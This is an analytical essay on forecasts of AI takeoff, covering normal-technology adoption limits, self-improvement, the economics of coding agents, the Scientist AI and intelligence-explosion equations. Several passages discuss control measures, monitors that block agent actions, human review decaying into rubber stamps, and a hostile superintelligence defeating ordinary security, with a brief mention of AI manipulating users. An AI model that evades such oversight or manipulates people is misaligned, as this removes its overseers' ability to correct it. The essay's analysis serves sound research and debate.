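By 2025 it was hard to defend limited AI by predicting many narrow programs, because a single language model could already translate, write code and discuss the law. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended it differently in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accepted that AI's capabilities would probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they expected its power, meaning its ability to change the world, to stay limited because people decide what a system can access and how far to trust it.

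"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Narayanan has since compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution, so the forecast is for AI that is transformative in the full sense, but over decades.

### From a method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into stages, each slowed by its own constraints. Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference. The language model is the method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. In early adoption, individuals use the product to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, the industry changes, for instance by tailoring software to each user.

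Turning a method into a product can take a long time. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect better data. But that loop took over two decades, because each round had to be safe before developers could attempt a larger one. Much of what an AI would need to know about a particular workplace is also unwritten, so it may have to learn separately in each organisation.

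Errors in testing slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

Finally, people have to change how they work, which can take decades. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people.

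### Control without a superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of two common ideas about control. If a person has to approve every action, the person either approves actions without properly checking them or loses to a competitor who skips the approval. Training the AI to have good values leaves safety decisions to the system that people are trying to control. They prefer methods between these extremes, many of them borrowed from other kinds of engineering. Operators can audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible and install automatic stops. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks and supervising AI.

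This would be much harder if the AI were vastly more intelligent than its supervisors. They doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful way to describe the problem, because intelligence isn't a single measurable quantity and power is what matters. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. The relevant comparison is therefore between an AI and people using AI.

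They concede that a person can add almost nothing to the machine in chess, but they think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, it could prove them wrong.

Comparing AI with people assisted by tools is sensible for most current work, but superintelligence is still a coherent idea. It could mean AI that no longer benefits from a human partner, as has happened in chess. Whether that can happen across most intellectual work is an empirical question that the argument about tools doesn't answer.

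### The laboratories adopt first

The most detailed reply came from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expects this kind of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

The paper argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone, and one study found that 76% of them had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such figures don't show how people use AI. In an American Medical Association survey, the uses included transcribing dictated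 notes, and only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about the wider economy. The AI Futures Project's stronger point is that an intelligence explosion doesn't need the wider economy. AI companies are lightly regulated, know how to use AI and can adopt a new model as soon as they have trained it, so nearly everything that slows adoption in hospitals and factories is weak there. Slow adoption elsewhere would then make limited AI less likely to transform the world first, because a transformation that takes thirty years leaves a lot of time for stronger AI to overtake it.

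The reply also disputes the other proposed limits on AI progress. A teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may reflect how inefficiently AI learned from data, which could change. On superintelligence, the reply argues that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was obviously more intelligent than a tree shrew. Human forecasting has also improved since the 1980s, first when researchers identified unusually good forecasters and then when they found better ways to combine forecasts. Anyone who had declared at an earlier stage that forecasting had reached its limit would have been wrong.

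On control, the AI Futures Project objects that ordinary security measures are designed for ordinary adversaries. A good password stops most criminals but not a determined state intelligence agency, and the group thinks a hostile superintelligence would be more like the agency. The objection holds if such an AI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods are meant for systems that operators can still monitor, and the AI Futures Project agrees that the methods would be valuable while such monitoring is possible.

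In another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens considers the two predictions about forecasting and persuasion already wrong or about to be, but concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the job market of 2035. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to predict that chief executives would hand most of their big decisions to AI. An AI that could make those decisions well would be hard to call normal, and the executive would probably no longer be in charge in any useful sense.

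### What the authors changed

Narayanan and Kapoor had written only a few sentences about recursive self-improvement in 2025. In the September guide, they wrote that they didn't expect it to produce superintelligence, because an AI can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

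By July 2026 the exception was part of the main argument, no longer a footnote. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but denied that any achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he still expected AI's effects to take decades.

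The concession narrows the disagreement considerably. If the framework holds only until self-improvement produces a discontinuity, it can't be used to show that no discontinuity will happen. It is still a good explanation of why a very capable AI could take a long time to change a law firm or a hospital.

### Twice the code, a few more releases

Programming is the best place to test that account, because AI is unusually good at it and few regulations delay programmers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The monthly average per active developer rose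 from 21.2 to 44.3.

Part of that rise might have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI use had raised output by 46% by the end of the study. Two other methods, which compared AI users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

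Developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. In the main estimate, starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and most of the gain came later, as developers used it more. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people need time to learn. But developers reached the target in ten months, which is very fast even for an enthusiastic company with no limit on AI spending.

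Writing code is also only one part of producing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits, the individual changes programmers save, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Yet developers started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, MIT Sloan reports. App stores received more new apps, but people didn't download more of them.

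Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic model with that elasticity, output *Y* depends on AI's contribution *A* and people's contribution *H* as follows, if both carry equal weight:

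*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and people's contribution both start at 1, raising *A* to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI would raise it by no more than 26% if people's contribution stayed the same. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why much more code can produce few extra releases.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which AI compresses the middle layer, and argues that better AI alone won't compress the other two.

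The company that He and colleagues studied gives some reason to doubt this. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, so the company automated much of the checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. People were still formally in the loop, but many of them had become rubber stamps, as the 2025 essay warned.

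Reviewing code is only a small part of deciding what to build and getting it to customers, so the rest of that work may well take longer to automate. Still, companies have a strong incentive to automate whatever slows them down. The equation limits output only if people's contribution stays fixed and AI can't take over any of it.

### An AI that explains and predicts

Others think AI will have to be limited on purpose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI", a highly capable AI with no goals of its own. It would have two parts. One would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate how probable each is. The other would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories.

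Suppose a chemist asks whether a new process will cause an explosion. One theory, which is 90% likely to be correct, implies a risk of 0.1%, and a rival theory, which is 10% likely to be correct, implies a risk of 20%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. A system that used only the most likely theory would report 0.1% and miss nearly all of the risk.

A Scientist AI would also be trained to treat a sentence on the internet as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than as something to imitate, and to estimate separately the probability that it is true. The correct probability depends on the data and the system's starting assumptions, not on what the reader does next, so the system should have no incentive to flatter or manipulate anyone. This is an attempt to address Yudkowsky's worry about a program that chooses its words for their effect on the user.

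Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in funding. At that point the Scientist AI was a research plan, and nobody had shown that the method could match the best language models. Averaging over every plausible theory is impossible for complex questions, so the system would need a neural network to approximate the answer, and the approximation could be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

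A Scientist AI would also be less convenient than an agent. It could rank the likely causes of Anthropic's crashing training jobs, but an engineer or another program would have to run the tests. A user could automate this with a program that repeatedly queries the model for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries it out, which is the old argument that tools become agents. The design can't stop users from adding goals this way, because it removes them only from the model itself.

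Bengio and colleagues partly answer the commercial objection by proposing to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A company could then keep its agents and still have a use for the safer system. But the agents would still do the work, so the first transformative AI would be an agent supervised by a limited system.

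### Superintelligence for chosen fields

Microsoft's proposal restricts the fields in which a system works. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI division, set out the idea of "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 and formed a team to pursue it. He wanted AI that far exceeds people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, without becoming an unbounded, highly autonomous system. He described what to build more than a technical method for keeping a system within its field.

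The best example at the time was a diagnostic system Microsoft had described a few months earlier. It reads the start of a difficult case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asks questions, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. It was right in up to about 85% of cases, against 20% for a group of practising doctors, although the doctors weren't allowed to consult colleagues or look anything up. This is superhuman performance on a narrow task, but the restriction came from the job Microsoft gave the system, which works by coordinating general language models and did best with one of OpenAI's.

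A developer can build a limited product cheaply by putting it on top of a general model. But somebody has to build the general model first, and whoever owns it can give it other jobs. Ngo's argument that one broad system costs less than many separate ones also applies here. Restricted products have an advantage in fields like medicine, where buyers and regulators want evidence that a system works for a specific purpose. They have much less of an advantage in AI research, where developers benefit from a system that can investigate whatever goes wrong.

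### What the market builds and what people could choose

Optimists about limited AI often combine two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that companies will produce controllable, limited AI because customers want it, and the second is that people could produce it if they decided to.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly make the first claim. They expect market forces, supplemented by regulation, to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their best example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival, Cruise, lost its licence and was set to close. However, a crash is easy to blame on the car. They acknowledge that market forces worked much less well for social media, where it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

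AI that does research could lead to either limited, controllable AI or explosive self-improvement. A model that ruins a training run costs its developer money immediately, so developers will correct such failures. The gradual loss of human understanding is harder to measure in money. In the study by He and colleagues, people checked less of the code and the available measures of quality barely changed, so the company had little commercial reason to return to closer checking. Anthropic likewise says it is speeding up its work by delegating more of its AI development to AI. In both cases, developers had commercial reasons to prefer systems that follow instructions, but also to give those systems more work with less supervision.

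The Scientist AI falls under the second claim, and so does *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025). Weston and Foerster, researchers at Meta, want developers to train AI to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, so that both improve. They think this is safer and more achievable than AI that improves itself. If they are right about the difficulty, a limited system is the easier target. But developers would still have to choose to build it, and a developer that had built a good research partner might then find it profitable to remove the human partner.

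Narayanan makes the second claim too. He and Kapoor describe their framework as both a prediction and a prescription, and in his keynote he urged researchers to set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI. That advice would be unnecessary if the market would reliably set those boundaries. But the choice can determine which AI comes first only if it also binds developers who would choose differently. Even if one laboratory shows that a limited system works, a competitor could still build an unrestricted one first.

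## 2025: The case that an undiscovered method could still come suddenly

A competitor like that might not need a large company's money. Steven Byrnes, who studies what AI would be like if it learned the way the brain does, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a small group could go from an obscure prototype to superintelligence in two years or less, on hardware that a keen gamer might own. He estimated that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

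Byrnes's essay is the strongest recent case that explosive AI is easier to build, but only in the sense that he expects nearly everything to be easy once someone finds the missing idea. He expects the idea itself to be hard to find.

### One method for everything

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the whole sheet runs more or less one learning method, which starts from a random state and picks up vision, language, movement and reasoning. He points out that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Like Yudkowsky, he also notes that people later invented farming and computers with the brains they already had. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about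 what the six layers do, and the simulations based on them are only toy models.

The brain is good evidence that some other learning method works, but weaker evidence that the method is simple, because even a short genome can encode many separate tricks.

Byrnes thinks language models lack this core and always will, though he doesn't defend this belief in the essay. His test is whether a group of AIs could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, as groups of people do without help from a more intelligent species.

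Byrnes gives a smaller example in the comments. To get a language model to run a restaurant, he expects developers to collect emails and files from successful owners, or to build a simulated restaurant for practice. Human owners take over a restaurant and figure it out without either, and he expects the new kind of AI to do the same in any job. If he is right, most of the work of fitting AI to each workplace, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow everything down, would disappear.

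### A gaming chip and a few weeks

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train an AI from scratch and run it at human level and speed. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new method would need at most about 2 × 10²², a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took. That might take many months on a single gaming chip, but he expects researchers to use ten or more data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. These figures are roughly consistent, since ten chips each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do 1.2 × 10²² in two weeks.

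One reader objected that the AI wouldn't fit in memory. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming chip. But nobody knows whether an AI needs as many parameters as the brain has synapses, as this objection assumes. If Byrnes has underestimated the compute by a factor of a thousand, training would cost about as much as GPT-4's did, which a large AI company could easily afford but a hobbyist couldn't.

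### Thirty person-years

In the essay's most unusual estimate, Byrnes guesses that getting from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says that *AI 2027* puts the figure in the millions.

Byrnes reasons that a brain-like AI wouldn't get the head start that language models got from imitating human text. It would have to work its way up, as AlphaZero did in chess, and for a long time it would be worse than the language models people already had. He thinks any obstacle that could keep it from reaching superintelligence would also have kept it from using language or doing original intellectual work. So by the time it could do something impressive that language models can't, it would have overcome most of the difficulties.

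Developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies learn. Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slow progress to name a bottleneck that would allow visibly intelligent AI but hold back superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he expects the 100,000 or so existing papers on the details of the brain to help them. But being unable to name a bottleneck is only weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has seen the method yet.

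None of this requires an AI that improves itself. Fifteen researchers without AI help could do 30 person-years of work, the top of Byrnes's range, in two years. At the bottom of the range, a single training run goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, people who expect language models to take off suddenly think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI's research effort will rise even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right method, so ordinary effort will be enough.

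Self-improvement could still follow and shorten the final stage of development. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky gives it too much weight, because the decisive change would come earlier, when an AI gained an ability that works in every field, including AI research.

He also expects hardly anyone to use the new AI before it is superintelligent. Until the last year or two before then, it would be less useful than a language model, except perhaps in robotics. Its developers wouldn't need revenue to buy chips, and their engineers would do better to improve the current version than to turn it into a product. The developers might also hold it back for testing or because they were worried about safety. So Christiano's four-year doubling of world output would never happen.

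In this forecast, limited AI comes first, as better and cheaper language models that people take for granted like mobile phones, but it doesn't transform the world. The forecast can be right only if language models stall and stay stalled until the new method arrives, which Byrnes estimated was probably 5 to 25 years away.

### Greenblatt's reply

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered in the comments, largely by applying Christiano's argument to a method that doesn't exist yet. If an early, worse version needed a thousand times as much computation as a brain to match a human expert, a small team couldn't run it, but a company with a large data centre could, and the AI would probably already beat people at some tasks. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody to automate big parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming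 chip.

He also doubts that a simple core means quick progress. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, he says, yet it took many years of research to reach the models of 2025. Developers could also train a brain-like AI on human data, even though the brain relies less on imitation. That would make early versions useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, so progress would be smoother.

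Greenblatt measures skill at Go in standard deviations, a unit of how far someone is from the typical player. He puts a skilled player at about 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman program at about 7.5. Based on AlphaGo Zero's training, he estimates that going from the first level to the second takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that is reaching the level of top human experts, he expects each tenfold increase in computation to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

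Greenblatt gave these rough odds in 2025:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a better-funded group has powerful AI | 3% |
| A sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress, before AI can do all AI research | 10% |
| A jump of that size at any time before extreme superintelligence | 20% |
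| Language models are the main route to human-level AI or fully automated AI research, if either arrives before 2035 | 65% |

Greenblatt's 3% is for a much stricter event than the one Byrnes forecast, since Byrnes allows up to two years, so it isn't Greenblatt's probability that Byrnes is broadly right. Greenblatt even thinks AI safety researchers somewhat underrate sudden jumps. He counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, but only at about two to one, which would lower a 90% probability of a sudden takeoff to 82%.

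### Where they still disagree

Byrnes replied that imitation might make a brain-like AI worse. For example, when Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If a module in her brain made her repeat his words in similar situations, she would probably learn less. Greenblatt answered that the brain's method doesn't have to use human data directly, as long as developers can find some use for the data. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, since human games helped the first AlphaGo become very strong.

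Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. If there are twenty parts, researchers who have found a few might have an AI that is mediocre or extremely expensive, with years of work left. A different reader compared the task to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines from simpler ones that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

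Byrnes's own answer was that a mediocre brain-like AI wouldn't count as impressive, because language models could already do the same things. His estimate of 30 person-years therefore depends partly on how good language models are. The better they are, the later a rival method starts to look impressive, and the less work remains after that. But better language models would also have changed the world more by then. When Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, Greenblatt pointed out that the comparison implied they would automate a substantial share of human work first. It also implied that the new method would need vast computing resources to overtake them.

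They also disagree about how long a new method would take to become efficient. Greenblatt expects this to be the slow part. Byrnes's response, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), disputes the common view that language models have become cheaper to train through a long series of better algorithms.

He relies heavily on a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of key innovations by removing them in small experiments, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations in the literature contributed a further gain of less than tenfold. According to MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, most of the gain came from innovations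 that help more as training runs get larger. The main one was the transformer, the network design used in nearly all language models.

Byrnes concludes that better learning algorithms had made training only about ten times more efficient since 2018, not counting the transformer and Chinchilla's correction to the balance of text and parameters. He attributes much of the other progress to better data and to fitting programs to particular chips. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a program that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. He roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better algorithms and 2.5 from fitting the program to the chips. He expects a brain-like AI to become efficient quickly, because it wouldn't depend on human data and its training runs would be cheap enough to repeat constantly.

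Byrnes calls this history fairly weak evidence, and he raised his estimate to tenfold after readers listed newer techniques that the study hadn't covered. The study fits Greenblatt's view at least as well, because if the transformer's advantage grew with scale, the next method's advantage might also appear first on a large cluster.

A new method could also arrive suddenly inside a large company. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander notes that the transformer is nine years old. With nothing else to go on, he gives a 25% chance that an equally important idea will appear within three years. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to scale up first, and they have now done that. He expects progress with the new method to start where language models stop and continue at the same rate. But if the method were as efficient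 as Byrnes thinks, something that needed ten chips would suddenly have whole data centres to run on, and progress could be much faster than before.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI without finding a far better method, which is odd if one exists. Byrnes conceded that such late discoveries are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he listed a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers, because nobody had won the $1 million prize for proving it. He thought that even billions of dollars might not have produced a proof, and that one could still turn out to be elegant.

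In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

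Byrnes's example still supports his view in one respect. The problem went unsolved for 167 years and was then solved years earlier than experts expected, and he thinks the missing method will arrive the same way. But the proof so far is not elegant. A machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge says in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* that it contains far more mathematics than he had imagined necessary as a student. A much shorter proof may exist, and in any case one theorem is little evidence of how simple the brain's learning method is.

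The proof counts more strongly against his view of language models. In 2025 he expected them to remain an aid to researchers, like a code editor or a search engine, and never to do research autonomously as people do. He also thought that imitation naturally limited them to existing human knowledge. Claude's contribution went well beyond both limits. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One technique in it doesn't work for whole numbers, so he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

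However, Claude had help from Alpöge, who supplied the starting point and the substitute. Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, because a computer can check an answer and a model can learn from a huge number of attempts, while running a company for years offers no such check. Byrnes's prediction that language models will never build a billion-dollar business without human help therefore remains open, as does his claim that the cortex uses a better method.

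The proof also makes it more plausible that language models will help find that method. Byrnes doubted that they would find it by themselves, and said he might not care if they did, because the dangers he worries about begin afterwards. But their finding it would matter for which kind of AI comes first, because AI working under human direction would then have made a major scientific discovery before the explosive kind existed. Byrnes's low estimate of the compute required makes this easier to imagine. If a few chips are enough to train an AI with the right method, a company could have thousands of agents testing candidate methods, with feedback almost as quick as in mathematics. The method might then come sooner than Byrnes expected, but probably from a large AI company rather than someone working in a basement.

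## 2025–2026: Whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips

Byrnes expected the explosion to come from a method nobody has found yet. A company might also set off an explosion with the language models and chips it already has, by letting AI take over the research that improves the models. Whether progress would then accelerate or fade depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which several researchers tried to estimate in 2025 and 2026.

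Most of these estimates start from the point where AI can do every task in AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes such a system as able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Estimates that start there help answer how long that system would have to change the world before a much stronger one replaced it. They can't show that explosive AI is easier to build than useful AI, because a company with such a system already has extremely useful AI.

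### A growing workforce and harder ideas

The standard model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out for AI:

*Ȧ* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of compute. *Ȧ* is the rate at which *A* rises, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the rate of progress. λ is usually lower than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

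If AI does all the research, the workforce equals the compute assigned to it, *C*, multiplied by the quality of the software:

*L* = *CA*

Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the first equation gives:

*Ȧ* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β). With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, which means *r* (λ/β) is above 1.

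Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so *r* is 1.5. When software quality doubles, the workforce also doubles, which speeds up research by 52%. But ideas become harder to find, which slows research by 24%. The growth rate rises by 15%, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. Swapping the two values makes *r* 0.67. The larger workforce then speeds up research by 32%, but the difficulty of finding ideas slows it by 34%, so each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last.

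Small differences add up over many rounds. These are the lengths of the doublings in months, if the first takes six months:

| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| Tenth | 1.7 | 20.9 |
| All ten together | 35 | 121 |

In the middle column the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. That can't happen, so the equation must stop applying before then.

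*r* shows whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ were 1 and β were 0.67, *r* would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take only 0.79 times as long as the last. Ord instead uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the first example rather than 1.5. Both versions exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values aren't otherwise comparable.

### What past progress suggests

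Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so researchers estimate *r* from research done by people, comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. In Eth and Davidson's crudest example, the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of about 4, an estimate they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

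Better estimates come from particular fields, where researchers can count the people who published papers. Eth and Davidson collected several from the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, later added more:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Eth and Davidson |
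| Computer vision | 1.3 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | Eth and Davidson |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, while the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1. They argue that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

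Companies were buying far more compute during these years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* may therefore be lower than the historical figures. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools, and including them would raise *r*. Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for these omissions, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. They gave a software-only explosion a 30% to 60% chance if AI automated all AI research, the hardware stayed the same and people didn't intervene.

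Progress could be fast for a while even with *r* below 1, because automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce from the number of tokens OpenAI can generate, about ten trillion a day. An AI produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. This estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it is based on the assumption that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's. In Eth and Davidson's example, the larger workforce initially doubles software quality in a month. With *r* at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in about ten months.

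Chan and colleagues calculate that, with *r* above 1, AI progress could run ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The first takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of the current doubling time for software progress. The growth rate is ten times higher after about eight and a half doublings.

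The calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although the theory normally limits λ to 1. Reducing λ to 1 while keeping the same *r* would lengthen the estimate from 17 months to about 23. The calculation also starts at today's pace, as if millions of new AI researchers made no immediate difference, so its estimate is probably too long. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty about *r*.

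Acceleration can't continue forever, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. No one has measured this range. One reason to expect large gains is that a person seems to need only about 10²⁴ operations' worth of brain activity to grow up and learn a profession, while by early 2025 companies were already using close to 100 times as much to train their largest models.

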